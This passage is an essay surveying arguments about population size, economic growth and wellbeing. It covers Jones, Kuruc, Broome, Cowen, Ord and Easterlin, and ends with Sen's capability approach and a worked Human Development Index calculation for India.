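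None of this assumes that additional lives are good in themselves. To work out which birth rate would be best, Jones also assumes that the families in the model value having more descendants as well as higher incomes. In one calibration, the best outcome has the population growing by 1.16 per cent a year instead of shrinking by 0.5 per cent, with people spending 46 per cent of their time on children instead of 12.5 per cent. This result depends partly on how much the families value descendants, not only on how the model treats ideas.

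Machines could make new ideas depend less on the number of people. Jones accepts that artificial intelligence might keep living standards rising while the population falls. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which machines take over a growing share of the work of producing both goods and ideas. New ideas speed up automation, which produces more ideas, but the tasks that people still do limit how much is produced. If automation continues as it has in American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth in the model explodes around 2060. The more research machines do, the weaker the argument that we need more people for their ideas, though this doesn't affect the argument that good lives are worth adding.

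### What has happened where birth rates fell

Births per 100 people fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), a research summary from MIT's Stone Center. Contrary to what many economists would expect, the study it summarises found that output per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, according to the abstract quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. Wages also grew faster in American regions with lower birth rates.

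Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, attribute this to a scarcity of young workers, which leads firms to invent and adopt labour-saving machines. Places with low birth rates do have more patents for such machines. To check that low birth rates were not just a by-product of growth, they also used differences in countries' losses in the Second World War. The effect came from having fewer young people rather than from a smaller population as such.

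This evidence counts against the fear that a country with few births must become poor. It bears less on Jones's result, because ideas cross borders. A Japanese firm can use a drug or a machine developed in the United States, so Japan's living standards depend on the number of researchers worldwide, not just in Japan. No comparison between countries can show what happens when the number of researchers falls everywhere. Output per working-age adult also leaves out the cost of supporting a larger share of old people.

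Turner (2025) makes a related point in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* about poor countries, where persistently high birth rates can leave too little money for schools and too few jobs. More people may still produce more ideas in the long run, but children who never get a decent education will probably contribute few of them.

### Counting lives instead of years

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, accepts the standard equation but rejects the usual conclusion. A larger population makes discoveries sooner, but the people who live before each discovery also arrive sooner. Suppose that researchers will find a cure for a disease after humanity has lived another trillion person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year). A population of 10 billion finds the cure in 100 years and a population of 5 billion finds it in 200, but in both cases people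 live a trillion person-years without it.

The world had about 1.25 billion people in 1850, and people have lived very roughly 560 billion person-years since then. If the population had stayed at its 1850 level, as in Mill's stationary state, reaching that total would have taken about 450 years, so people would have arrived at today's knowledge around 2300. This delay would not have increased the number of people who lived without those discoveries.

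The exact balance depends on λ being 1. If researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1 and a smaller population spread over more years does better. If people forget ideas, a larger population does better, because more people benefit before the knowledge disappears. Kuruc thinks duplication probably matters more, though hardly anyone has measured forgetting.

In the Empty Planet scenario, living standards hit a ceiling because so few people are born later to have ideas and benefit from them. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year forever has only as many person-years ahead of it as today's population would live in a century at constant size. The loss is a long series of richer lives. Someone can regret this because they want more good lives, or because those lives would have raised the average over the whole of history. But if we compare people by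 the order in which they are born, nobody in the shrinking population has to live worse than their counterpart in a stable one.

Kuruc concludes that the important question is whether a larger population now means that more people will ever live. It would if an asteroid were going to destroy humanity on a fixed date. If the danger came from a future invention, a larger population might just create that invention sooner.

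Kuruc's argument is less convincing for people who are already alive. A patient who needs a cure in the next 20 years is worse off if it takes 40, and fewer births in the meantime don't make up for the delay. So the argument about ideas still works for people alive today. But children born now will need two decades or more before they can invent much, which limits how much they can help today's adults.

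### The appeal to self-interest

Jason Crawford's *Why you, personally, should want a larger human population*, published by Roots of Progress, rests its whole case for a larger population on benefits to people like the reader. Crawford belongs to the progress studies movement, named in 2019, which studies what causes scientific, technological and economic advance and how to speed it up. He rejects the total view because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and argues instead that a larger population is better for every individual. Another billion people would include a thousand more with one-in-a-million talent. Larger markets would pay for more cancer drugs and more expensive films, and everyone would have a wider choice of careers, friends and partners.

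Some readers replied that many things people want, such as homes in popular cities, places at famous universities and high status, cannot be shared. That is a good objection to the word "every", because a person who mainly wants a house in a crowded city and has little use for new films or inventions could easily lose from a larger population. Another reader suggested educating more of the people we already have. This would increase the number of researchers for a long time, since so many people still lack good schools. Jones argues that education cannot replace population growth forever, because each generation starts from nothing and a fixed number of years at school brings it to about the same level.

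Daniel Frank complains that Crawford never explains how faster progress makes anyone's life better. Frank sees progress only as a tool for helping existing people flourish. The United States has grown richer faster than other rich countries without matching gains in happiness or lifespan. Frank quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who observes that average Canadian families have become about twice as wealthy in his lifetime but feel as short of money as ever, partly because they compete for bigger houses.

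Frank is right that Crawford's list needs a further argument that more choice makes lives better. That argument is easy to make for a cancer drug but hard to make for a bigger house or a wider range of films. Ord suggests a use for extra people that Mill might have liked. If the population doubled, creative workers and researchers could work 20 hours a week instead of 40 and still produce as many new ideas as they do now.

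Even if everyone would benefit from a larger population, this doesn't give any particular person a reason to have a child. Parents bear most of the burden of raising children, while everyone benefits from the ideas those children produce. *The Depopulation Panic*, a review credited to Kritik Bakis, accuses Spears and Geruso of avoiding this problem by separating the world's choice about population from each family's choice about its size. It argues that the world's choice is just the sum of the families' choices. The two are connected, but governments can make a choice easier without making it for anyone. Spears and Geruso note that pregnancy is a free choice in both France and South Korea, yet the French birth rate is more than twice as high.

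### Crowding and the climate

More people also means more competition for land and water, as Mill feared. Ord distinguishes a soft limit, the largest population the world can support if people carry on as they are, from a hard limit, the largest it can support if they change everything they can. The world may be near its soft limit for food because people use so much farmland to produce meat, but it could feed many more if they ate less of it. A shortage caused by rich people's diets could be called overconsumption just as well as overpopulation, since even two people could run out of food if the stronger one insisted on having all of it.

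The hard limit is still the wrong guide for policy if people won't make the changes it requires. In the meantime, rich buyers can outbid poor ones for food, and the poor go hungry. Ord accepts this point and leaves open whether the world has too many people or too few.

Spears and Geruso argue that a falling population would come too late to help with climate change. Countries have to stop adding greenhouse gases within a few decades, before the population peaks, and once each person adds none, the number of people makes no difference. Karpf objects that they assume governments will meet their targets. If governments fall far short, a smaller population in 2150 would produce less pollution, though most of the damage might already have happened.

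### Whether additional good lives are good

Spears and Geruso's second argument is that it is better for the world to contain more good, and that good lives are part of that good. Almost everyone can accept the first claim, but the second is disputed. To support it, Spears and Geruso ask readers to imagine that half the people they know and love had never existed. Readers would not have known what they were missing, but they can still be glad these people are alive.

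Ord points out that fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland. He thinks it would have been a great loss if the islands had stayed empty while the rest of the world went on as it did, and he finds it astonishing that campaigners casually propose reducing the world's population by a billion.

Both examples start with people who actually lived. We may be glad our friends exist because we love them, and nobody loves the friends they would have had in a world with twice as many people. People react differently when the example starts with an empty place. Few regret that no one settled Antarctica ten thousand years ago and built a happy civilisation there. Perhaps they should, but these examples mostly show that people are attached to the world they know.

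Ord points out that philosophers disagree about how to value additional lives. He doesn't claim that the examples settle the matter, but he concludes that it would be reckless to leave those lives out. This is a good reason to state the value one gives them, though it doesn't show that the value is above zero.

### The neutrality intuition and Broome's objection

In 1967, Jan Narveson defended the neutrality intuition about additional good lives by arguing that someone who never exists has no unmet claim to happiness. His argument does not explain why a miserable life would count against creating someone.

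The philosopher Johann Frick offers an explanation in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) by comparing having a child with making a promise. You shouldn't make a promise that you will have to break, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if you create someone, you have reason to want their life to go well. This counts against creating a person who is bound to suffer, but it gives you no reason to create a happy person.

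The comparison explains both halves of the intuition with one principle, but it is less clear that happiness works like a promise. A promise matters because someone is relying on it, whereas joy seems worth having even if nobody was. The comparison will probably not persuade someone who already thinks that joy adds to the world.

John Broome raises a different problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose two people have a welfare of 10 each, and a third could join them with a welfare of either 4 or 8. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good. But the world where the third person has 8 is plainly better. So a defender of neutrality has to say that the larger world is neither better than the original, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

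Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can make an overall result count as neutral even when other changes involved are clearly good or bad. The following example applies the objection to a newcomer whose ideas help everyone else.

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Never exists |
| B | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 4 |

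B is A with one good life added, so it is not better than A. B is better than C, because the newcomer gains 4 while the other two lose only 1 each. If C were better than A, then B would also be better than A, which it isn't. So C is not better than A, even though everyone in A is better off in C and the newcomer has a life worth living.

This is a problem for anyone who hoped to accept the argument about ideas and reject the one about additional lives. In C, the third person makes the other two richer, but under the neutrality intuition we still can't call the result an improvement. By the same reasoning, we may also be unable to say that a large future population with high living standards is better than a small one with lower living standards.

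One way out is to say that C is better than A because it is better for the two people who exist in both, even though B is better than C and not better than A. Few philosophers accept this, because it breaks the rule that if B is better than C and C is better than A, then B is better than A. Another is to adopt a critical level, as Broome does, but this gives up neutrality for nearly all lives. A third is to judge each future by how well its people live, whatever their number, but this brings back the problems of the average view.

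Broome's objection makes the neutrality intuition harder to defend than it first seems, and it supports the second argument more strongly than examples about absent friends do. It does not prove that every additional good life is an improvement.

### A constant population or a growing one

Karpf points out that Spears and Geruso's arguments for a constant population equally support an enormous one. He also criticises them for ignoring prominent campaigners for higher birth rates such as Elon Musk, whose foundation helped pay for their research. This funding doesn't weaken their arguments, but Karpf is right about what they imply. In Jones's equation, a growing population gets richer faster than a constant one. And if good lives are worth adding, only the harm from crowding could justify stopping at 10 billion.

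Spears and Geruso can answer that they can know an endless decline is worse than a constant population without knowing what size is best. They recognise that some readers will think 5 billion flourishing people are no better than 500 million who live equally well, and ask those readers whether the population should ever stop shrinking.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so we have reason to prevent its extinction even if we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. A population of 500 million could keep humanity going as well as one of 10 billion. Someone who accepts only this reason can agree with Spears and Geruso that birth rates must eventually return to about two children for every two adults, but needn't mind if that takes another century.

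## Cowen's argument for economic growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should put economic growth ahead of almost every other goal. Mill and his successors disagreed about how many people there should be, whereas Cowen is mostly concerned with how fast people get richer. His own summary in the online journal Cato Unbound (2019) goes roughly as follows:

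1. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and nobody has an agreed way of weighing the gains against the losses.
2. Nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society, so this problem largely disappears when the difference in wealth is big enough.
3. Small differences in growth rates become big differences in wealth if they last.
4. The welfare of future people matters as much as ours.
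5. Therefore, we should maximise sustainable economic growth, as long as we respect human rights.

Cowen wants to maximise what he calls Wealth Plus. *The Clear and Comprehensive Case for Growth* (Schwarz, 2019) describes this as the total value produced over a period, including leisure, household production and environmental amenities. If two households start cooking each other's dinners for pay, GDP rises but Wealth Plus stays the same, because it already included the meals they cooked at home. Cowen's earlier article, *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), points out that an eighteen-hour working day might also raise GDP. The lost leisure would count as a loss in Wealth Plus.

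*Stubborn Detachment* (2019), a hostile review in Current Affairs, tells a fable about villagers who keep feeding things into machines to get slightly better suits and food, until they have killed every animal on earth. This is a better objection to maximising GDP than to maximising Wealth Plus, which would fall as the villagers lost their leisure and surroundings. But measuring Wealth Plus requires someone to decide how much a forest or a free afternoon is worth, and a more sympathetic review by the Cato Institute questions whether people could ever agree. Cowen needs only rough comparisons, since few disputes about the value of leisure could reverse the ranking of two societies when one is three times as rich. When the difference is smaller, the ranking again depends on the conflict of values he hoped to avoid.

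### One per cent and two per cent

Income per person that starts at $20,000 reaches about $54,000 after a century of growth at 1 per cent a year, and about $145,000 at 2 per cent. According to Cowen, if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

The table compares the two growth rates. Its last column applies the welfare function that Adhami and colleagues used for Mexico and Japan, u(c) = 4.87 + log c, to a population that starts at the American level of consumption in 2006.

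| Years | Income at 1 per cent (multiple of today's) | Income at 2 per cent (multiple of today's) | Ratio of the two incomes | Extra welfare per person from faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 200 | 7.3 | 52.5 | 7.2 | 29% |

The gap in welfare is much smaller than the gap in income because, under this function, exponential growth in income raises welfare by only a constant amount each year. Over the century, faster growth still adds about as much welfare per person as ten extra years at today's level. This supports Cowen's conclusion, but less strongly than the income figures alone would.

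It is also uncertain whether any policy can raise the growth rate permanently. Cowen distinguishes between brightening every light bulb for one year, inventing a bulb that lasts longer, and founding a laboratory that speeds up the discovery of better bulbs. Only the laboratory raises the growth rate. In the economist Robert Solow's standard model, saving more makes a country richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, and an economy eventually recovers from a disaster. In models with increasing returns, more resources lead to faster growth, so the loss from a disaster compounds over time. Cowen doesn't claim to know which kind of model is right, but thinks that even a modest chance of increasing returns should count for a lot when the future is long.

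Jones's equation creates a further difficulty because, in his model, a permanently higher growth rate requires a faster-growing population, so better research policy speeds growth up only for a while. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen says he expects the world's population to stabilise and then decline slightly. If Jones is right, good policy can still make everyone in the future richer than they would have been, but the advantage will not keep compounding.

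### Counting future people equally

Economists often discount future benefits, which means giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death 200 years from now counts as much as about 131 deaths 300 years from now. Cowen and Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. Cowen denies that a person's welfare matters less because of when they live, though he accepts that a future benefit may never arrive and that a dollar is worth less to richer people.

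In a review also called *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that most people behave as if they care little about the distant future, and that a consistent set of moral preferences can represent this attitude. That is true, but people can be consistent and still be wrong. Cowen has to rely on readers finding the death in the Cleopatra example unjustifiable, as most of them probably will.

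Giving future people equal weight is different from wanting more of them. If ten billion people will be alive a century from now whatever we do, faster growth makes those people richer, and that gain per person is enough to count as an improvement. Most of Cowen's examples work this way. He compares living in Denmark with living in Burkina Faso, or Denmark today with Denmark in 1930, and we can tell which is better without knowing how many people live in each.

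### Where the number of people matters

Wealth Plus is a total, so it doubles if a society is copied exactly. Under Cowen's rule as stated, a country whose population grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone stays just as poor does better than a country with a constant population whose people get 1 per cent richer each year. He could avoid this by using Wealth Plus per person, and hardly any of his examples would change. He has a reason not to use each country's average, because poor immigrants can lower it while becoming far better off. Using the world average would solve that problem without rewarding larger populations.

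Almost any policy changes who is born, because it alters when people meet and conceive children. Parfit imagined a generation that buries nuclear waste, which kills millions of people much later. Those victims would never have existed if their ancestors had handled the waste differently, so burying it seems to have harmed none of them. For the same reason, growth over a century may not make any particular person richer than they would have been. Cowen answers that the safer policy produces much more good overall, whoever enjoys it, and admits that this is "a little oddly collectivist". But he doesn't need the total view here, because the average view gives the same ranking if the two futures contain the same number of people.

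The number of people matters more in Cowen's argument about survival. He thinks it much better for civilisation to continue 300 years from now than for it to have ended, and a longer future contains more people. Wiblin, his interviewer, asked whether he was taking the total view. Cowen replied, "Subject to rights constraints. Yes."

Yet according to one reader's notes on *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen also resists the Repugnant Conclusion, because very small benefits should not add up to great moral importance, however many people receive them. He couldn't say this if he simply added up welfare, but he also values beauty, justice and discovery, which a huge population living on "Muzak and potatoes" would lack. He still needs to explain how much an additional ordinary life is worth. His case for growth doesn't need an answer, but his concern for human survival requires either that additional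 lives have some value or a reason like Frick's, that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

### Rights and ordinary morality

Cowen says little about which rights should limit the pursuit of growth, beyond protection from things like murder and torture. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Cowen explains why these rights have to be nearly absolute. If we could trade a right against other values, the benefits of growth would outweigh it over a long enough period, and the right would no longer protect anyone. He makes an exception only for preventing a catastrophe like the end of the world.

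Caplan argues that such strong rights should make Cowen a pacifist and a supporter of open borders, since modern wars kill innocent people and immigration controls stop willing employers from hiring willing workers. Cowen could reply that his short list of rights doesn't include a right to immigrate. That reply works less well for war, because bombing cities is hard to distinguish from the killing his list prohibits.

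Cowen also uses growth to answer the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give most of their money to the very poor. In 2007, Cowen estimated that dividing the world's income equally would give everyone about $3,500 a year, and that this average would fall quickly because people would have little reason to work. He argues that investing the money would do more for the poor in the long run. The same reasoning could justify moving money from a disabled great-grandmother to a talented entrepreneur. Cowen suggests that rights might rule this out, but most people would object to it even if it violated nobody's rights.

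In Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard finds it odd that Cowen's radical concern for the future leads to such familiar advice as working hard, saving, loving one's family and avoiding nuclear war. Cowen replies in Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019) that he also wants governments to spend much less on the old and more on the young, and most people to give up intoxicants and donate a tenth of their income. These would be large changes, but most of his advice would still be sensible for someone who cared only about the next fifty years.

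### Whether growth makes people happier

Even if growth continues, it improves people's lives only if greater wealth does them good. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin questioned whether it does. Within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people. But Americans were not clearly happier in 1970 than in 1946, although they had become much richer. Economists call this contrast the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people judge their incomes against their neighbours', so they feel no better off when everyone's income rises.

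Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and they found no income above which this relationship disappeared. Japan had been a common example of growth without rising happiness, but the wording of its survey questions had changed, and satisfaction had risen during periods when the wording stayed the same. The United States remained an exception. In later work with Daniel Sacks, they estimated that satisfaction rises by roughly 0.35 standard deviations for each unit increase in log income. At that rate, a century of growth at 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent would raise average satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation.

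Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor (2022) reply that Stevenson and Wolfers mixed up short-run and long-run changes. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, but over longer periods countries that grow faster don't show significantly faster gains in happiness. American income per person more than tripled between 1946 and 2014 without a lasting rise in reported happiness.

More recent evidence makes it less likely that individuals stop benefiting at a moderate income. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) reanalysed reports from 33,391 working Americans, who had recorded how they felt at random moments. For most people, happiness rose with income well beyond $100,000 a year, but for roughly the unhappiest fifth it levelled off at about $100,000. The study compares people at one time, however, so some of the difference in happiness may come from being richer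 than others, and growth cannot make everyone richer than others.

Cowen accepts that reported happiness may level off in rich countries and offers two explanations. The first is that as people get richer, they may expect more before they call themselves happy. Kenyans, for example, report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do, though they are not healthier. The second is that surveys leave out people who died for lack of a medicine. The second explanation is convincing, and we can check it against mortality figures. The first is plausible too, but if happiness can rise while reported happiness stays level, we need other evidence that it is rising. Cowen notes that people keep trying to earn more, but they would do the same if they were competing for status.

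None of this requires more people to be better, since Stevenson and Wolfers and Easterlin all compare averages.

### How much a decent life needs

If people benefit from wealth mainly by escaping hardship, the world may already produce enough. In *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?*, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan (2024) list the goods and services that a decent life requires, such as nutritious food, housing, healthcare, schooling, a refrigerator, transport and a phone. They estimate that 8.5 billion people could have all of these with about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. Poor countries would produce more of these goods and services, and rich countries would have to cut unnecessary production.

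Max Roser reached a very different answer in *How Much Economic Growth Is Necessary to Reduce Global Poverty Substantially?* (2021). He counts anyone living on less than $30 a day as poor by rich-country standards. If every country had Denmark's average income and its fairly equal distribution, few people would be below that line, but the world economy would have to be about five times as large.

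Most of the disagreement is about what to measure. Hickel and Sullivan count physical resources and imagine an economy organised to meet a list of needs, whereas Roser counts money and uses an existing society, Denmark, as the model. Nobody has run a whole economy the way Hickel and Sullivan propose, so their figure shows what is physically possible more than what governments could achieve. Roser's figure may overstate what poor people need, because Danes also spend money on things that do little for their welfare.

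Cowen's best reply is that a list of needs includes only things people have already invented. Redistribution in 1900 could not have given a sick child penicillin. Hickel and Sullivan can answer that the remaining 70 per cent of resources leaves plenty for research. Their estimate therefore counts against the idea that growth in output is the only way to end poverty, but not against trying to make new discoveries.

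### Bringing progress forward by a year

Cowen assumes that getting to a better future sooner is good. Toby Ord tests this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) by asking what would happen if science, technology, the economy and social norms all suddenly moved a year ahead of where they would have been.

Let v(t) be the welfare people enjoy in year t, and suppose humanity ends at time T. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

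V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

Moving everything forward by a year replaces v(t) with v(t + 1). If the end date stays fixed, for example because an asteroid will arrive then, the change in value is:

∫₀ᵀ v(t + 1) dt − ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = ∫ from T to T+1 of v(t) dt − ∫₀¹ v(t) dt ≈ v(T) − v(0)

Humanity skips a year at the present level and gains one at the final level. But if some future invention will destroy humanity, moving progress forward also moves the end forward, to T − 1. The change is then:

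∫ from 0 to T−1 of v(t + 1) dt − ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = −∫₀¹ v(t) dt ≈ −v(0)

A future of only three years shows both results.

| Future | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Progress moves forward, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Progress and the end both move forward | 2 | 3 | None | 5 |

Ord compares the last case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer. He argues that historians can prove that progress has improved people's lives so far without showing whether it also brings the end of humanity closer. He doesn't claim that progress is bad overall.

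Ord says that the last case has both a lower total and a lower average, but he averages over the original period, including the year when nobody is alive. If we average only over the years when people are alive, average welfare rises from 2 to 2.5. Someone who cared only about that average would welcome the change.

People with the neutrality intuition can't dismiss the loss so easily. If the population is constant, most people who would have lived through the last year have already been born, and they now die a year younger. In the example, people gain 2 over the first two years and the last generation loses 3. So Ord's argument requires that years of life matter, but it hardly depends on whether additional people matter.

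### Replies to Ord

Suppose the end date is fixed with probability p and otherwise moves forward with progress. The expected change is:

p × [v(T) − v(0)] − (1 − p) × v(0) = p × v(T) − v(0)

Moving progress forward is therefore good in expectation if p is greater than v(0) ÷ v(T). Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough. He considers this a promising way to defend progress.

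But much depends on what v measures. In his interview with Wiblin, Cowen doubted that life could ever be a hundred times better and thought that we could perhaps make it twice as good, and quite a bit longer. If the population stays constant and lives become twice as good, p has to be above 50 per cent. A final level ten times as high is much easier to imagine if v measures total welfare and the future population is much larger, so this defence may well depend on the premise that more good lives make the world better.

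*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord on the blog Irrationality Community, argues that futures with a fixed end probably contain more value than those in which humanity destroys itself, since self-destruction suggests that humanity governed itself badly and never spread far beyond Earth. The reply adds that this could be outweighed if self-destruction is much more likely, say 15 times as likely when the other futures are only ten times as valuable. However, the value of the whole future is the wrong thing to compare, because a year's head start adds one year at the final level, whether that future lasts a thousand years or a million. Spreading through space supports the argument only if it raises the final level, for example by greatly increasing the number of people.

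The same reply summarises an argument by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024), who question whether faster progress brings existential catastrophe closer. Some dangers come from staying at a certain stage of technology. If nuclear weapons create a small risk every year until somebody invents a reliable defence, inventing it sooner means fewer dangerous years. Richer people may also be willing to spend more on safety. The argument holds for a danger that lasts until technology moves past it, but not for an invention that is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

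Cowen similarly argues that growth makes societies more stable. He says poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to survive a drought, and a country that stops growing may become unable to pay for defence or science. Ord finds it plausible that steady growth keeps societies stable, but notes that this might justify speeding up growth when it is 2 per cent a year and not when it is 5 per cent. Cowen told Wiblin that the United States, then growing at 2.7 per cent, was nowhere near growing too fast. This addresses the worry about instability, but not the worry that particular inventions are dangerous.

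If some kinds of progress are riskier than others, we don't have to speed them all up together. Ord suggests it may be better to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay some technology. Cowen's rule isn't much help in deciding which kinds to favour, because two inventions that add equally to growth may carry very different risks.

### The moral debate within progress studies

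Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named progress studies in 2019, and people in the field have argued about its moral basis ever since. In March 2022, Jason Crawford and the philosopher Gregory Salmieri held a workshop on the subject at the University of Texas at Austin. The announcement, the Salem Center's *Moral Foundations of Progress Studies* (2022), said there was "no consensus on the moral basis" for valuing progress. It also left open how to measure progress and who should benefit. The organisers hoped participants would at least agree on what the main questions were and what broad answers people had proposed.

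The programme included theories of well-being, challenges to the claim that the last two centuries were progress, and a session on safety and human extinction. Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch were to speak by video. In its notice of the event, the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to increase well-being, linked to slides on what the Easterlin paradox means for progress studies.

Crawford has called for a new philosophy of progress because he thinks the nineteenth-century one was naive. Its supporters expected technology to bring peace, considered progress inevitable, and admired growth in everything from science to population. The First World War made much of this look foolish. Crawford wants to judge progress by human well-being and to answer questions about war, pollution and whether moral progress can keep up with technology. He doesn't think progress has to benefit everyone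 equally, but says he would be troubled if only a small elite had gained from it.

Crawford developed this view in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began to publish in instalments in 2024. He argues that science, technology and industry are good because they serve human life, well-being and agency, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives. By this standard, growth is valuable as a means, and a larger population is an improvement only if it helps the people in it. Cowen, by contrast, accepts the total view within the limits of rights. Both can support the same research and reforms, but they have different reasons to care whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another million.

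## The Human Development Index and the capability approach

Crawford judges progress partly by people's ability to shape their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier built a theory, the capability approach, around a similar idea. In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), he argued that we should compare people by what they are able to do and be, not by how much they own or how satisfied they feel. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked with him on the theory and later developed her own version. The capability approach also influenced the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990 and which is probably the best-known alternative to national income.

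### What people do and what they could do

Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, reading a newspaper or visiting friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. His best-known example compares someone who fasts for religious reasons with someone who has no food. Both are undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could have eaten.

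In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen expresses the distinction in symbols. Slightly simplified, let x be the goods a person has and f a way of using them. What the person achieves is:

b = f(x)

The person's capability set contains everything they could achieve with the goods and uses open to them:

Q = {f(x), for every available x and f}

In the fasting example, b is the same for both people but Q is different. Sen rejects income as a measure of how well people live because the same x can give two people very different sets. A bicycle, for example, takes someone who can ride it to the next town but is no help to someone whose legs are paralysed.

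In the capability approach, "doing more things" means having more real options. A woman who takes a second job because her rent has gone up does more than before but may have fewer options. A pensioner who can now afford to travel but prefers to stay in the garden has gained options without doing anything new. Two households that start cooking each other's dinners for pay still have the same choice of dinners as before.

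Sen judges a capability set by how good its options are rather than by counting them. Three dreadful options are worth less than three good ones, and twenty new brands of washing powder hardly change anyone's life, so someone has to decide which options matter.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Creating Capabilities* (2011). She argues that people should be able to live a life of normal length; have good health; move about safely and make their own choices about sex and children; use their senses, imagination and thought; form emotional attachments; plan their own lives; live with others and be respected by them; live with concern for animals and nature; play; and take part in politics, own property and work on equal terms.

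Nussbaum argues that every government should bring each citizen up to a minimum level of all ten capabilities. Better hospitals can't make up for a lack of free speech. Adults may decline to use their opportunities, so a country doesn't fail its citizens just because some of them never vote. Nussbaum accepts more compulsion for children, because a child who never learns to read loses many options later.

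Sen refused to fix a list of capabilities, arguing in a 2004 article that the right list depends on its purpose and that citizens should settle it through public discussion. Nussbaum had already objected that without a list, the approach cannot distinguish valuable freedoms from the freedom to pollute a river or harass women. This is a strong objection to praising freedom in general, but public discussion could also rule out those freedoms. The harder problem for Sen is that the discussion may leave out the people who most need it. Nussbaum's list avoids that risk, but people who reject an item on it can fairly ask why a philosopher's judgement is better than theirs.

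### Calculating India's score

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created the HDI. Sen at first doubted that a single number could represent anything as varied as capabilities, but Haq persuaded him that only an equally crude figure could compete with national income.

The index combines three scores, each of which normally lies between 0 and 1:

health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)

education = ½ × (expected years of schooling ÷ 18 + mean years of schooling ÷ 15)

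income = (ln y − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Here y is gross national income per person in dollars, adjusted for prices in each country. Expected years are the years of schooling that a child starting school now can expect, and mean years are the average that adults aged 25 and over have had. The logarithm gives each extra dollar less weight than the one before. Because the scores are multiplied, a very low score for one component lowers the index more than it would in a simple average.

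India entered UNDP's "high human development" group for the first time in the December 2026 report. The table uses its figures for 2025, as the Indian politician Kamlesh Bhagatkar gives them in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (2026).

| Component | Figures for India | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72.5 years | 52.5 ÷ 65 | 0.808 |
| Education | 13 expected years, 7.3 mean years | ½ × (0.722 + 0.487) | 0.604 |
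| Income | $10,332 per person | 4.638 ÷ 6.620 | 0.701 |

The product of the three scores is 0.342, and its cube root is 0.699. UNDP's published value is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs could account for the difference.

If India had twice as many people, with the same life expectancy, schooling and income per person, its HDI would be the same. Someone can therefore treat a rise in the index as progress without assuming that more people is better.

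However, some activity that improves nobody's life raises the HDI. If Indian households cooked each other's dinners for pay and recorded income rose by 2 per cent as a result, India's HDI would rise by about 0.001, as much as it rose between 2024 and 2025.

The index also measures what people have achieved and what they earn, not what they could have done. The difference matters little for life expectancy, since few people choose to die young. It matters more for education, because years of schooling don't show what anyone learned, as Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) points out. Other official statistics have the same limitation. According to Bhagatkar, 77 per cent of Indian men over 14 have a job or are looking for one, but only 34 per cent of women do. To judge women's capabilities, we would need to know how many of the other 66 per cent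 could take a job if they wanted one.

Averages also hide who has the opportunities. UNDP publishes a second version of the index that falls as inequality in health, education and income rises, and India scores only 0.490 on it.

### Who sets the weights

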